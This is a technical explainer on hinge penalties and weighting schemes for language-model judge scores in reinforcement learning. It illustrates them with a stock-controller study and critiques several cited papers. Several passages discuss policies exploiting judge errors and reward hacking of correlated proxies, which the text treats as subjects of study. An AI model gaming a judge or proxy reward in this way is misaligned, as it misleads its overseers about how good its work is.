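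The hinge's corner at θ also has drawbacks. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) study simulated robots that must keep some cost under a limit. They argue that a penalty which starts only at the breach gives the robot no reason to keep a margin and makes training change abruptly at the limit. If the slope simply continues on the safe side, a robot can earn so much by staying far from danger that it never does its job. They instead use a curve with a small bonus on the safe side that soon levels off. Applied to judge scores in its simplest setting, this curve would give a bonus of 0.63 for a 4 and 0.86 for a 5.

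Giving a bonus for scores above θ seems a worse tradeoff with a language-model judge than with a simulated robot. A simulator measures the penalized quantity exactly, but a judge makes errors, and the bonus rewards the policy for exploiting the judge's errors in scoring good responses.

### When the penalty enforces the minimum

One clear mathematical advantage of the corner is that a finite coefficient can make the best policy meet the requirement exactly. The requirement is that a policy's average score be at least θ, and the *constrained problem* is to find the policy with the highest average task reward that meets it. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, studied the equivalent problem for simulated robots, where an average cost must stay below a limit. They replaced the limit with the penalty κ · max(0, average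 cost − limit) and proved that the two problems have the same solutions if κ is large enough, which makes it an *exact penalty*.

κ is large enough if it is at least equal to the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the amount of task reward the best policy could gain for each unit by which the trainer relaxed the requirement. With several constraints, κ must be at least as large as the largest multiplier. A judge score below the threshold also violates a constraint, so the result applies to the hinge penalty too, with λw_d in place of κ for each dimension.

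Suppose an assistant's average clarity score is 2, the threshold for that average is 3, and each extra point lowers its task reward by 0.3. With a weight of λ = 1, each point gained below the threshold reduces the hinge penalty by 1.

- If λ is 0.2, every point gained loses the policy 0.1 overall, and it stays at 2.
- If λ is 0.4, every point gained earns it 0.1, and it climbs to 3 and stops.
- If λ is exactly 0.3, all averages from 2 to 3 are equally good.

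The theorem by Zhang and colleagues has a small error. It allows κ to equal the largest Lagrange multiplier, but then some solutions of the penalised problem may violate the constraint. The penalised and constrained problems are guaranteed to have the same solutions only if κ is strictly larger.

With a squared hinge in the same example, the best average falls short of 3 by 0.15/λ, so it is 2.85 when λ is 1 and 2.985 when λ is 10. No finite λ closes the gap, because the squared hinge is almost flat near the threshold. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to squared and logarithmic penalties. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) does use a squared hinge, but adds an adaptive multiplier that supplies the missing pressure at the limit.

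An exact penalty also pushes behaviour only as far as the threshold. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the robot's average cost settled at 46.2 under a limit of 50, and in another it settled at 0.51 with a limit of 0.5. The stock controller's three weak dimensions, however, ended well past the threshold. Perhaps better behaviour did not reduce its task reward, in which case the task reward itself would have raised the scores, or perhaps the calm market raised them.

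The theorem describes the best possible policy, which training may not find. The proof also assumes that the constrained optimum maximises task reward minus violations weighted by the optimal Lagrange multiplier. That is reasonable if the policy can be any rule, but it may not hold for a neural network of fixed size. Choosing a very large κ to be safe doesn't work either, because the practical algorithm estimates constraint violations from the previous policy's behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues show that the worst-case error of this estimate grows in proportion to κ. With a language-model judge, the constraint applies to the judge's scores, and the theorem doesn't establish that those scores are accurate.

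### A bound that needs no prices

A trainer rarely knows the Lagrange multipliers, but in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) offer a guarantee for language models that needs only a limit on the size of the reward. They maximise average helpfulness minus λ times a hinge on average harmfulness, which a trained classifier scores from 0 to 1. They state that if every reward is between −R_max and R_max, and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the best policy exceeds the harmfulness limit by at most ε.

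The derivation is short. Let A be the best policy that respects the limit and B the best policy under the penalty, and let v be the amount by which B exceeds the limit. A pays no penalty, and B does at least as well as A on the penalised objective, so

reward(B) − λv ≥ reward(A)

It follows that B is at least as helpful as A, and that

v ≤ (reward(B) − reward(A)) / λ

Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, so the difference between two rewards can be as large as 2R_max. The safe condition is therefore λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. Pandit and colleagues get half that value because their proof takes A's reward to be at least zero, which their stated assumption doesn't guarantee.

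The missing factor can change which policy scores higher. Suppose a harmless policy has a reward of −1, a harmful one has a reward of +1 and exceeds the limit by 0.15, and the trainer wants to keep the excess within 0.1. The published condition gives λ = 10. The harmful policy then scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is higher than the harmless policy's −1, so the condition fails to guarantee the bound. With λ = 20, the harmful policy scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower than the harmless policy's score.

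The constant should depend on the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, because adding 100 to every reward would raise R_max without changing which policy is best. The published constant is correct if rewards run from 0 to R_max or, like the stock controller's, are never positive. The bound is also pessimistic by design. When rewards run from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.01 calls for a λ of 200, although a much smaller λ might exceed the constraint's optimal Lagrange multiplier and remove the violation entirely. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose λ by trial instead of calculating R_max.

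### A hinge on the average, or an average of hinges

Both theorems apply the hinge to an average. The formula for R' seems stricter when the judge scores responses one at a time, because each response is then penalized for its own shortfall. Suppose a policy scores 5 half the time and 2 the other half, with θ at 3. Its average score is 3.5, so a hinge on the average gives no penalty. If the hinge is applied to each response, the 5s have no shortfall and the 2s have a shortfall of 1, so the average shortfall is 0.5.

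The average of the hinges is never smaller than the hinge of the average (Jensen's inequality), because good scores can cancel bad ones only if the scores are averaged first. Pandit and colleagues use both versions. In training they penalise the average, arguing that enforcing the limit on every response would be brittle. When the finished model answers a user, they can have it write several candidates, subtract from each one's helpfulness score a hinge penalty based on that candidate alone, and pick the candidate with the highest result.

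An average can hide more harm when behaviour is more uneven. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared methods for simulated driving in *SafeRL-Kit*, which has the same lead author as the exact-penalty paper. They note that a limit on the average over whole trips inevitably allows some unsafe trips, so they placed the hinge on the expected future cost from each situation separately. On a road with dense traffic, this method had an average cost of 4.3 per trip, where each unit is a moment of collision or of leaving the road, compared with 9.2 for a method that limited the average across trips. The two reached their destinations about equally often (73% and 74% of trips). The methods differ in other ways, but a third method that also set its limit situation by situation had a low cost too (3.3, with 68% of trips completed).

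The stock study shows how much the choice can change a penalty. Its starting averages for the three weak dimensions cover only the situations the controller handled badly. Over all 200 validation episodes, GPT 5.4's scores average roughly 2.8 for risk calibration, 3.3 for routing and 3.1 for adaptation. A hinge on those averages would penalise only risk calibration, and the total penalty would be about 0.02 instead of 0.16.

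The opposite happens with error recovery, whose average score suggested that it needed no correction. In volatile markets it averaged 3.1 over 44 episodes, but the reported standard error implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. If the scores were roughly normal, the average shortfall per episode would be about 0.4, as large as routing's initial shortfall.

### Noise in the scores

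A judge's score can vary even when the quality doesn't. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and the true quality is exactly θ. Half the scores land above the threshold and incur nothing. The other half land below it, by 0.8σ on average. The expected shortfall is therefore

σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

The hinge penalizes adequate work when noise in the judge's scores pushes its score below the threshold. Scores that are too high don't offset these penalties, because the hinge gives no bonus for exceeding the threshold. The average penalty shrinks as quality rises further above the threshold.

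| True quality | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|
| σ below θ | 1.08σ |
| Exactly θ | 0.40σ |
| ½σ above θ | 0.20σ |
| σ above θ | 0.08σ |
| 2σ above θ | 0.01σ |

Noise in the judge's scores smooths the hinge's corner. Just above θ, the policy still has an incentive to improve, proportional to the chance of a score below θ. That chance is 50% at the threshold and 16% at one σ above it. The resulting curve resembles the one that Hazra and colleagues designed. A modest amount of noise might help by encouraging the policy to keep a margin above θ.

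But the policy can also reduce the penalty by giving answers that the judge scores more consistently. For example, suppose a conventional and a less conventional way of answering a question both have a true quality of 3, but the judge scores the first with a σ of 0.3 and the second with a σ of 1. Their expected shortfalls are 0.12 and 0.40, so training favours the conventional answer as if the other were 0.28 points worse. Noise also weakens the exact-penalty result when the hinge applies to each score. No policy can keep every noisy score above θ, so some penalty always remains, and λ still determines how it trades off against the task reward.

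Averaging several judges' scores before applying the hinge reduces the expected shortfall caused by judge error. If three judges have independent errors, each with standard deviation σ, the error in their average score has standard deviation σ/√3, and the expected shortfall at θ falls from 0.40σ to 0.23σ. Applying the hinge to each judge first and then averaging the penalties leaves it at 0.40σ. For example, with a threshold of 3 and scores of 2, 3 and 4, averaging the scores first gives no penalty, while averaging the penalties gives a third of a point. Shared errors reduce the benefit. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.82σ instead of 0.58σ, and if all three judges make the same mistake, averaging does not reduce the error.

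Al Ridhawi and colleagues average the judges' scores before applying the hinge. They report that the spread of the combined score fell from between 0.41 and 0.46 with one judge to 0.29 with three, a drop of about a third, compared with the 42% expected if the judges were independent. It's unclear what this spread measures. They call it a per-episode standard deviation, but a single judge gives each episode only one combined score, which has no spread. If it is the spread across episodes, it includes real differences in the controller's behaviour, which good judges should agree about and averaging should preserve.

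### Whole numbers and default scores

The stock study's judges scored in whole numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers had tried a scale of 1 to 10, but the judges' scores agreed less. With θ at 3, one judge's shortfall can only be 0, 1 or 2. True qualities of 2.6 and 3.4 would both round to 3 and give a shortfall of 0, while a drop from 2.6 to 2.4 would raise the shortfall to 1.

Rounding also makes small average differences misleading. The average change of 0.14 points from rewording GPT 5.4's prompts means that roughly one score in seven moved by a point, since each score is a whole number. With a hinge, a move from 3 to 2 creates a penalty where there was none, while a move from 4 to 5 has no effect. Averaging three judges' scores reduces the steps to a third of a point. Lee and colleagues' method of weighting each possible score by the probability the judge assigns it would make the scale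 nearly continuous, at least for models whose probabilities are available.

A judge may also have no evidence for a score. The controller can't show that it recovers well from errors in a week without errors, and Al Ridhawi and colleagues write that the three judges gave error recovery a default score of 3 in all 82 such calm episodes. Elsewhere they give GPT 5.4's average for 82 calm episodes as 3.3. The two reports can't both be right if they cover the same episodes.

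The default score of 3 matters because it equals θ. A 3 normally means acceptable behaviour, but in these episodes it means "no evidence", and the hinge penalizes neither. This is harmless for error recovery, where making no errors is a good way to leave the judge without evidence. But a chatbot scored on how well it explains its uncertainty might learn to leave out claims that need explaining, because an episode with nothing to judge scores 3 and a clumsy explanation scores 2. A default of 2 would create the reverse problem, pushing the policy to produce something for the judge to score whether or not the situation called for it.

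Default scores also distort averages. Suppose two of eight episodes contain errors and score 1 for recovery, while the other six get the default score of 3. The average is 2.5, which is 0.5 below a threshold of 3. If the trainer leaves out the six episodes that had no errors to recover from, the average is 1 and the shortfall is 2.

### Choosing the threshold

Al Ridhawi and colleagues set θ at 3 because it is the midpoint of the scale. The rubric partly supports this choice, since it describes a 3 as acceptable. But judges differ in how generously they score. With a threshold of 3, a lenient judge that gives nearly everything a 4 almost never triggers the penalty, while a harsh judge penalises most good work.

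A trainer can correct for this by setting θ from the rate of false alarms. People first pick responses they consider acceptable, and the judge scores them. The trainer then sets θ so that only a small share of these scores, perhaps 5%, falls below it. If the scores average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, θ is about 3.0. If the judge is noisier and the standard deviation is 0.8, θ drops to about 2.5.

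The lower threshold lets more unacceptable responses through. If unacceptable responses average 2.8 with the same spread as the acceptable ones, the first judge would flag about two thirds of them and the noisier judge only about a third. The calculation should be done separately for each dimension. It should also be repeated during training, because the policy's responses will gradually become less like the ones people checked.

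A third approach is to find the score beyond which quality stops improving. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) call this score the *proxy point* in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations, using two rewards. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured how well its purpose matched, such as asking a question or giving information. They trained separate policies on each reward, without a KL penalty, and tracked quality with a different measure during training. For both rewards, quality averaged over five runs first rose with the reward and then fell.

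The proxy points also depended on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards together, and its peak lay at a different pair of scores from the two they had found separately. A threshold that suits one dimension alone may therefore be wrong once the policy trains on several related ones. The experiment was small, and it measured quality by averaging other automatic text statistics rather than by collecting human opinions. Finding the peak took several training runs, although they also propose a method that searches for it during a single run with regular quality checks.

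Moskovitz and colleagues use the proxy points as thresholds and consider two ways to treat a reward that has reached its threshold. One holds the score at that level. The other stops rewarding further increases, as the hinge does, but they warn that the score may then keep rising because of the other rewards. With the hinge penalty, raising a judge score above θ brings no further benefit from the penalty term, but nothing stops the score from going higher if the task reward favours the same behaviour.

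The midpoint and the false-alarm method both estimate the lowest acceptable score, while the proxy point is the highest useful score. Since the hinge has only one threshold, θ should lie between these two scores. If the proxy point is below the lowest acceptable score, the judge isn't good enough to enforce that minimum, and changing θ won't help.

Even a well-chosen θ works as intended only if a given score means the same thing for every response. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this for a reward model by comparing its choices between pairs of responses with those of a stronger model. The two agreed 76% of the time when the responses resembled the reward model's training data and 58% of the time when they didn't. The paper criticises Moskovitz and colleagues' approach for keeping the policy close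 to its starting point without distinguishing between these two kinds of response. A language model with a written rubric may be more accurate than a small reward model on unfamiliar responses, but these figures are a reason to check.

### Why this is not potential-based shaping

Some additions to a reward can't change which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the standard kind in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The trainer gives every situation x a number h(x), its *potential*, and adds to the reward for each move from x to the next situation x′

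γ · h(x′) − h(x)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. A chess program might get a bonus of 3 for winning a knight, but if it then loses the knight, it has to give the 3 back. Over a whole game the bonuses and repayments cancel, apart from the potential of the starting position, which no policy can influence. Good potentials speed up learning, and bad ones can slow it down, but the best way to play remains the same.

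A controller that loses 0.16 of reward to the hinge penalty for reckless behaviour can't regain it by behaving well later, so a policy that avoids the reckless behaviour ends up with more reward. This lets the penalty enforce a minimum standard. It also means that if the judge mistakenly gives useful behaviour low scores and λ is large enough, the best policy avoids that behaviour, and more training only moves the controller towards that policy.

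A trainer can't avoid this by turning the scores into potentials, at least for a language model that answers one prompt at a time. The only potential left at the end is the prompt's, which is the same for every answer, so the judge would have no influence.

### Which actions the penalty reaches

A penalty can change what a policy learns only if it is larger after some actions than after others. If every step in a task that never ends loses the same amount c, the discounted total falls by c/(1 − γ) for every policy, and their ranking stays the same. GRPO, which compares several responses to one prompt, removes such a constant more directly. Subtracting 0.16 from all 16 rewards in a group lowers the group's average by 0.16, so each response stays as far above or below the average as before.

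The constant matters if the policy can end the task. If an agent earns 0.10 of task reward per step but loses 0.16 per step because the judge always scores it below the threshold, it loses a net 0.06 per step and does best to quit at once. The constant in the capped-reward formula has the same effect. With a score of 2, a threshold of 3 and a coefficient of 1, the hinge subtracts 1 per step, while the capped reward without its constant adds 2. The hinge therefore encourages the agent to stop early and the capped reward encourages it to prolong the job, although the two are interchangeable in a task of fixed length.

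The stock controller can't stop the market, so a uniform penalty wouldn't affect what it learns. It is unclear whether its penalty was uniform. In Al Ridhawi and colleagues' formula, the reward is indexed by day, but the judges' scores aren't. The researchers say they average each dimension's scores over the three judges and the eight episodes of a cycle, and apply the penalty if any average falls below 3. They don't explain how those scores become a penalty for a particular day's action.

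If every day in the 40-day cycle received the penalty based on the cycle's average, the controller would have received the judges' scores only as a constant penalty. Suddenly adding a constant penalty can still disturb training for a while. With a γ of 0.99, a loss of 0.16 per day lowers the correct estimate of long-run reward by 16, and the networks that make this estimate need time to adjust. This disturbance does not depend on which behaviour the judges rated poorly, but it would be absent from the comparison run with λ at 0.

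The penalty seems more likely to have been based on each episode's own scores than on averages. The judges attached their failure labels to individual episodes. The reported averages for all three weak dimensions were also already above 3 in the second cycle, so a penalty on averages should have been zero by the third. The researchers write instead that the penalties had become much smaller by then, which makes sense if a few episodes still scored below 3.

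Even then the signal would be coarse. Each cycle would provide at most eight different penalties, and all five days of an episode would share one. In the episode with the rising VIX, the controller made its mistake on the third day and corrected it on the fourth, but the penalty would fall equally on both days. Hundreds of episodes could be enough to identify which action was at fault, because late reactions would appear in penalised weeks more often than prompt reactions would, but three cycles contain only 24 episodes.

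## Weighting the dimensions and assigning the penalty to actions

A dimension's weight w_d affects the policy only through the product λw_d. The penalty enforces that dimension's minimum only if λw_d exceeds the task reward lost by raising the score one point. Suppose an assistant loses 0.3 of task reward for each point it gains in clarity and 0.1 for each point it gains in caution. With λ at 0.4 and both weights at 1, the best policy meets both minimums. With weights of 0.5 for clarity and 1.5 for caution, gaining a point of clarity reduces the penalty by only 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 of task reward lost, so the assistant stays below the clarity minimum.

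Once the penalty weight λw_d on dimension d is large enough, raising it further doesn't change the best policy, whereas in a plain weighted sum any change in the ratio of the weights can change it. But training usually stops before reaching the best policy, and until then a larger weight gives its dimension more influence on the updates.

### Choosing weights by hand

The simplest method is to give each dimension a fixed weight. *OG-Rank* (Singh, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language model to rank the medical orders a doctor might want to place. GPT-5 judged the model's answers, and the reward weighted the decision itself at 3.0, safety at 2.0, and clinical validity, specificity and format at 1.5 each. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, uses weights from 0 to 3 and picks them separately for each type of task by comparing training runs.

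A language model can also choose the weights. Yang, Pan and colleagues (*Not All Criteria Matter*, 2026) show a model two criteria at a time and ask which matters more for the prompt. They ask in both orders and count a preference only if the two answers agree. The preferred criterion should then get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. For example, if the multiple is 2 and accuracy beats tone and format, which tie with each other, accuracy gets 50% of the weight and the other two get 25% each. When the answers contradict one another, the model compares the pairs again, and the method takes the weights that best fit the answers overall.

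Yang and colleagues kept the criteria and the yes-or-no verdicts fixed and changed only the weights. On six benchmarks of paired responses, scoring with their weights identified the better response 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than scoring with equal weights. Asking a model for all the weights at once made almost no difference. They tuned two settings of their method for each benchmark, which somewhat inflates its results.

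The weights also mattered in training. The table shows how often three small policies beat a reference model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction following, after adjustment for response length.

| Policy | Before training | Equal weights | Weights from comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

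For each policy, the better weights added at least as large a gain as training with equal weights had. These rubrics mix essential criteria with trivial ones, such as having a heading, so equal weights are a poor choice for them. Better weights would help less with a few broad dimensions already chosen for their importance.

### Weights from a later outcome

Al Ridhawi and colleagues set each dimension's weight to the rank correlation, over the 200 validation episodes, between GPT 5.4's score on that dimension and the Sharpe ratio (risk-adjusted return) of the next 20 trading days. They fixed the weights before the training cycles so that the controller couldn't change both its behaviour and the weights used to judge it.

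| Dimension | Weight (correlation with Sharpe ratio) | Share of all weights | Correlation with forecast accuracy | Correlation with avoiding large losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regime detection | 0.64 | 18.3% | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Strategy coherence | 0.62 | 17.8% | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Routing | 0.59 | 16.9% | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Adaptation | 0.58 | 16.6% | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Risk calibration | 0.55 | 15.8% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
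| Error recovery | 0.51 | 14.6% | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Equal weights would give each dimension 16.7%, so calculating the weights changed very little. At the starting scores, the hinge penalty was 0.162, compared with 0.166 if every dimension had the average weight of 0.58. The researchers report no test against equal weights, and such a test would probably have found no difference.

Even the order of the weights is uncertain. With 200 independent episodes, each correlation would have a standard error of about 0.05, and the overlapping 20-day periods make the real error larger. The order also depends on the outcome used to set the weights. Risk calibration has the second-lowest weight here, but it would have the highest if the weights were based on correlation with avoiding large losses.

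Correlation is also the wrong basis for a weight, which should reflect how much returns would improve if the controller's behaviour improved by one point. Correlation measures only how closely scores and returns move together, and market volatility could produce much of that by itself. GPT 5.4 gave lower scores on every dimension in volatile markets than in calm ones. If returns were also worse in volatile markets, scores and returns would move together even if the controller's decisions had no effect. Calculating the correlations separately for calm and volatile episodes would remove much of this effect.

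Training can also break a correlation that was real at the start. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward by its correlation with the true reward under a *base policy*, the policy before optimisation, and defines reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy had. The correlation describes only situations and actions that the base policy produces. For example, before training the stock controller may adjust its settings quickly mainly when the evidence of a market change is strong, so quick adjustments go with good returns. If training teaches it to react as quickly to weak evidence, its adaptation score may rise while its forecasts get worse.

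No set of weights rules this out in general. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy *unhackable* if raising it can never lower the true reward. It proves that if any policy is allowed, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. One practical response, from *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), is to train against a set of rewards that are sufficiently correlated with the true one, so that the policy can't rely on the flaws of any single reward.

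### Fitting weights to ranked examples

If people can say which of two responses is better, a trainer can choose weights that reproduce their ranking. Mu, Helyar and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They wanted a chatbot to refuse harmful requests briefly and without moralising, and to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

They broke the desired behaviour into *propositions*, yes-or-no statements such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user's request". A language model estimated the probability φᵢ that each proposition was true. Some further inputs combined these probabilities into the chance that a response belonged to a class such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". The total reward was

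R_tot = R_rm + Σᵢ wᵢ φᵢ

where R_rm came from a reward model trained only on helpfulness.

To fit the weights, they generated four responses to each prompt. For a harmful request, these were an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. Written rules ranked the four, and for every pair the fitting procedure minimised the *hinge loss*

max(0, 1 + R_tot(worse) − R_tot(better))

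The loss is zero once the better response leads by at least 1. Suppose the plain refusal is better than the preachy one, but the reward model gives the plain refusal 1.5 and the preachy one 2.0. The loss is 1.5. If the proposition "criticises the user's request" has a weight of −1.5 and is true only of the preachy refusal, that refusal's total falls to 0.5. The plain refusal now leads by 1, so the loss is zero.

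This hinge loss has the same formula as the hinge penalty, but it is used only before reinforcement learning begins, to adjust the weights by comparing two responses. The hinge penalty compares one score with θ and changes the policy's reward during training. The rule-based reward itself has no threshold, so making a desirable proposition more probable always raises it.

Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per type of request were enough. Most of the human effort went into labelling 518 responses to refine the grader's prompts. The largest grader model judged 94% of propositions correctly, and the smallest 44%.

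Mu and colleagues compared the resulting model with a chatbot trained on helpfulness data alone and with one also trained on human safety ratings. Members of the research team labelled the responses without knowing which model wrote them. The F1 score combines the other two columns and is high only if both are high.

| Training | Responses without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
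|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-Based Rewards had a clear advantage over human ratings, but their 1.3-point advantage over helpfulness data alone is within the margin of error. The safety gain is clearer on 790 harmful prompts from real conversations. Llama Guard, a safety classifier that played no part in training, rated 85.7% of the helpfulness-only model's responses safe, compared with 95.2% with Rule-Based Rewards and 98.8% with human ratings. Compared with human ratings, Rule-Based Rewards led to slightly fewer safe responses but far fewer needless refusals.

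The researchers also tried hand-set weights on a smaller policy. They gave five classes of response evenly spaced weights, from 1 for ideal to −1 for disallowed content, and ran a second version with the weights multiplied by 10. Overall F1 scores were close, at 94.1 for fitted weights, 93.1 for the small hand-set weights and 92.9 for the large ones. But the share of refusals in the ideal style was 76.7% with fitted weights, 2.9% with the small hand-set weights and 67.5% with the large ones.

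The small and large hand-set weights had identical ratios, so the difference between 2.9% and 67.5% comes from their size relative to the helpfulness reward. Fitting the weights sets this size automatically, because the required lead of 1 applies to the total reward. The same approach could set λ and the dimension weights together if the examples include trade-offs. A pair in which one response is better on every dimension can't show how to weight one dimension against another.

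### Weights from the reliability of scores

A trainer may also want to give less weight to scores that carry little information. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, measured this with *entropy*, which is zero when a rule always produces the same rating and highest when it produces every rating equally often. If p(z) is the share of responses that receive rating z, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

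and each rule's weight is proportional to e^(−H/T), with T set to 2. On a five-point scale, H can't exceed log 5, so the largest possible weight is √5, or about 2.2, times the smallest.

Li and colleagues had a language model rate the responses in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, then checked how often each rule favoured the response that people preferred. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate, and the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.84 to −0.96 across the datasets. On the safety part of RewardBench, a test for reward models, the better response scored higher 88.5% of the time with ENCORE's weights and 85.5% of the time with equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five subsets, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. They did not train a policy with these weights.

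Entropy is a doubtful measure of reliability because it treats real differences in quality as noise. A rule that gives every response a 4 has zero entropy and gets the largest weight, although it doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones, while one that uses all five scores equally often and always scores the better response higher has maximum entropy and gets the smallest weight. The theorem that Li and colleagues offer in support assumes the link between entropy and accuracy that it should explain, because they describe a "maximally entropic" rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses above incorrect ones.

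In the stock study, ENCORE would raise the weight of error recovery because of the judges' default scores of 3, even though those scores contain no evidence.

Agreement between judges measures reliability more directly. In the stock study, weights proportional to agreement would also be nearly equal, ranging from 15.5% for risk calibration to 17.8% for regime detection. Risk calibration would get the least weight because judges agreed on it least, even though it had the lowest starting score and was the best predictor of avoiding large losses.

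### Counting one fault twice

Weights on separate dimensions work as intended only if the dimensions measure different things. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare the problem to a doctor treating two blood tests for inflammation as independent evidence, in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*. In an example from Yang and colleagues, three overlapping criteria all reward recommending longer opening hours, so a response that includes this recommendation outscores a more informative one that explains benefits and drawbacks.

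In the stock study, the average correlation between the six dimensions was 0.26, and the highest was 0.41, between regime detection and routing. The tests with planted faults show more overlap. Contradictory decisions lowered GPT 5.4's score for strategy coherence by 2.2 points and its other five scores by an average of 0.5 points each, or 2.5 in total. If the scores were simply added, more than half of the loss would come from dimensions that the fault was not supposed to affect.

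The threshold reduces this double counting for dimensions that score above θ. If regime detection falls from 3.8 to 3.3, the penalty doesn't change. Routing started at 2.6, already below θ, so a further fall of 0.5 counts in full.

Shen and colleagues correct for overlap with the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the criteria vary together. Their weights are the row sums of Σ^(−1/2). For three criteria with equal variance, two of them correlated at 0.8 and the third independent, the weights are 30%, 30% and 40%. The correction is only partial. As two criteria become exact copies, their combined weight approaches 1.41 times that of a single independent criterion, when it should be the same. The method also removes criteria that overlap heavily, which deals with the worst cases.

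On 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, GPT-4o chose the better response 70.0% of the time with equal weights, 72.4% with weights from a language model and 73.3% with the correlation correction. With so few pairs, these differences could be due to chance. The three methods ranked in the same order on a set of about 10,000 human preferences, at 71.2%, 72.6% and 73.7%, which is better evidence.

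When several viewpoints independently lead to similar criteria, the repetition may indicate that the point is important. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, and deletes only exact duplicates. Repetition is weaker evidence in a rubric by a single author, where two similar dimensions may just be one idea in different words.

### How a veto differs from a weight

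A big enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty of any weight. In the stock study, the worst possible score for risk calibration lowers the reward by 0.15 × 0.55 × 2, or about 0.17, so any reckless behaviour that raises the task reward by more than that still increases the total reward. A *veto* prevents this trade-off by making the whole reward depend on one condition.

*CARE* (2026) multiplies the reward by 1 if a response meets every designated constraint and by 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* also sets the reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses a milder rule for policies that earn credit on easy criteria but fail the important one. It groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the response meets all of them.

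Singh and colleagues describe "hard vetoes" for catastrophic safety failures, but other scores can outweigh them. A veto only lowers the safety score to −3, the bottom of its range. With a weight of 2.0, that reduces the total by 6 points relative to a safety score of zero. An answer that fails this way but has perfect scores on the other four dimensions still gets 16.5, while a safe answer that scores 1 on everything gets 9.5. *RUBAS* likewise applies the penalty for breaking a non-negotiable criterion only to the dimension concerned.

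A multiplying veto also requires a reward that is never negative. The stock controller's task reward is typically around −0.96 and can't rise above zero, so multiplying it by zero after a violation would give the controller the highest possible reward. A trainer would have to replace the reward with a very low fixed value instead.

The other danger is that the judge makes mistakes. If each of six vetoes wrongly rejects 5% of good responses, and the errors are independent, about 26% of good responses lose their entire reward. Also, when every response in a group breaks the rule, a veto gives them all zero reward, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. Vetoes therefore suit conditions that a program or judge can check almost without error. A hinge is better for qualities that good judges disagree about, such as risk calibration, because a wrong judgment takes away less of the reward.

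### Charging the penalty to an output

The weights set the size of the penalty. Al Ridhawi and colleagues also divide each dimension's penalty between the stock controller's two outputs, the change in the cut-off for unusual days and the change in the blend of the two forecasts, because a fault may come from only one of them.

| Dimension | Charged to the cut-off | Charged to the blend |
|---|---|---|
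| Regime detection | 100% | 0% |
| Risk calibration | 100% | 0% |
| Routing | 0% | 100% |
| Adaptation, strategy coherence, error recovery | 50% | 50% |

At the starting scores, about 0.10 of the 0.16 penalty goes to the cut-off and 0.06 to the blend. The judges' failure labels can override this split in unusual cases.

By default, the blend receives none of the penalty for risk calibration, and the only failure label for that dimension also points to the cut-off. This is odd because the researchers' criteria describe a cautious controller as one that lowers the blend in volatile markets. When GPT 5.4 gave a 2 for risk calibration, its stated reason was that the blend had stayed too high. The researchers also report that risk calibration improved because the controller made larger changes to the blend.

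To test the mapping, they repeated the three cycles with every penalty applied equally to both outputs.

| | Targeted | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the three deficient dimensions | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Change in the other three dimensions | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| One-day error | 0.54% | 0.56% |
| Directional accuracy | 74% | 73% |

They conclude that uniform penalties damage behaviour that was already adequate, for example by moving the cut-off to fix a routing problem. The result fits that explanation, but they report one value per method and no error bars, so normal variation between training runs could explain some or all of the difference. It's also unclear whether "equally" means that each output received half the penalty or all of it. If each received all of it, the total doubled, so the test compares two sizes of penalty as well as two ways of dividing it.

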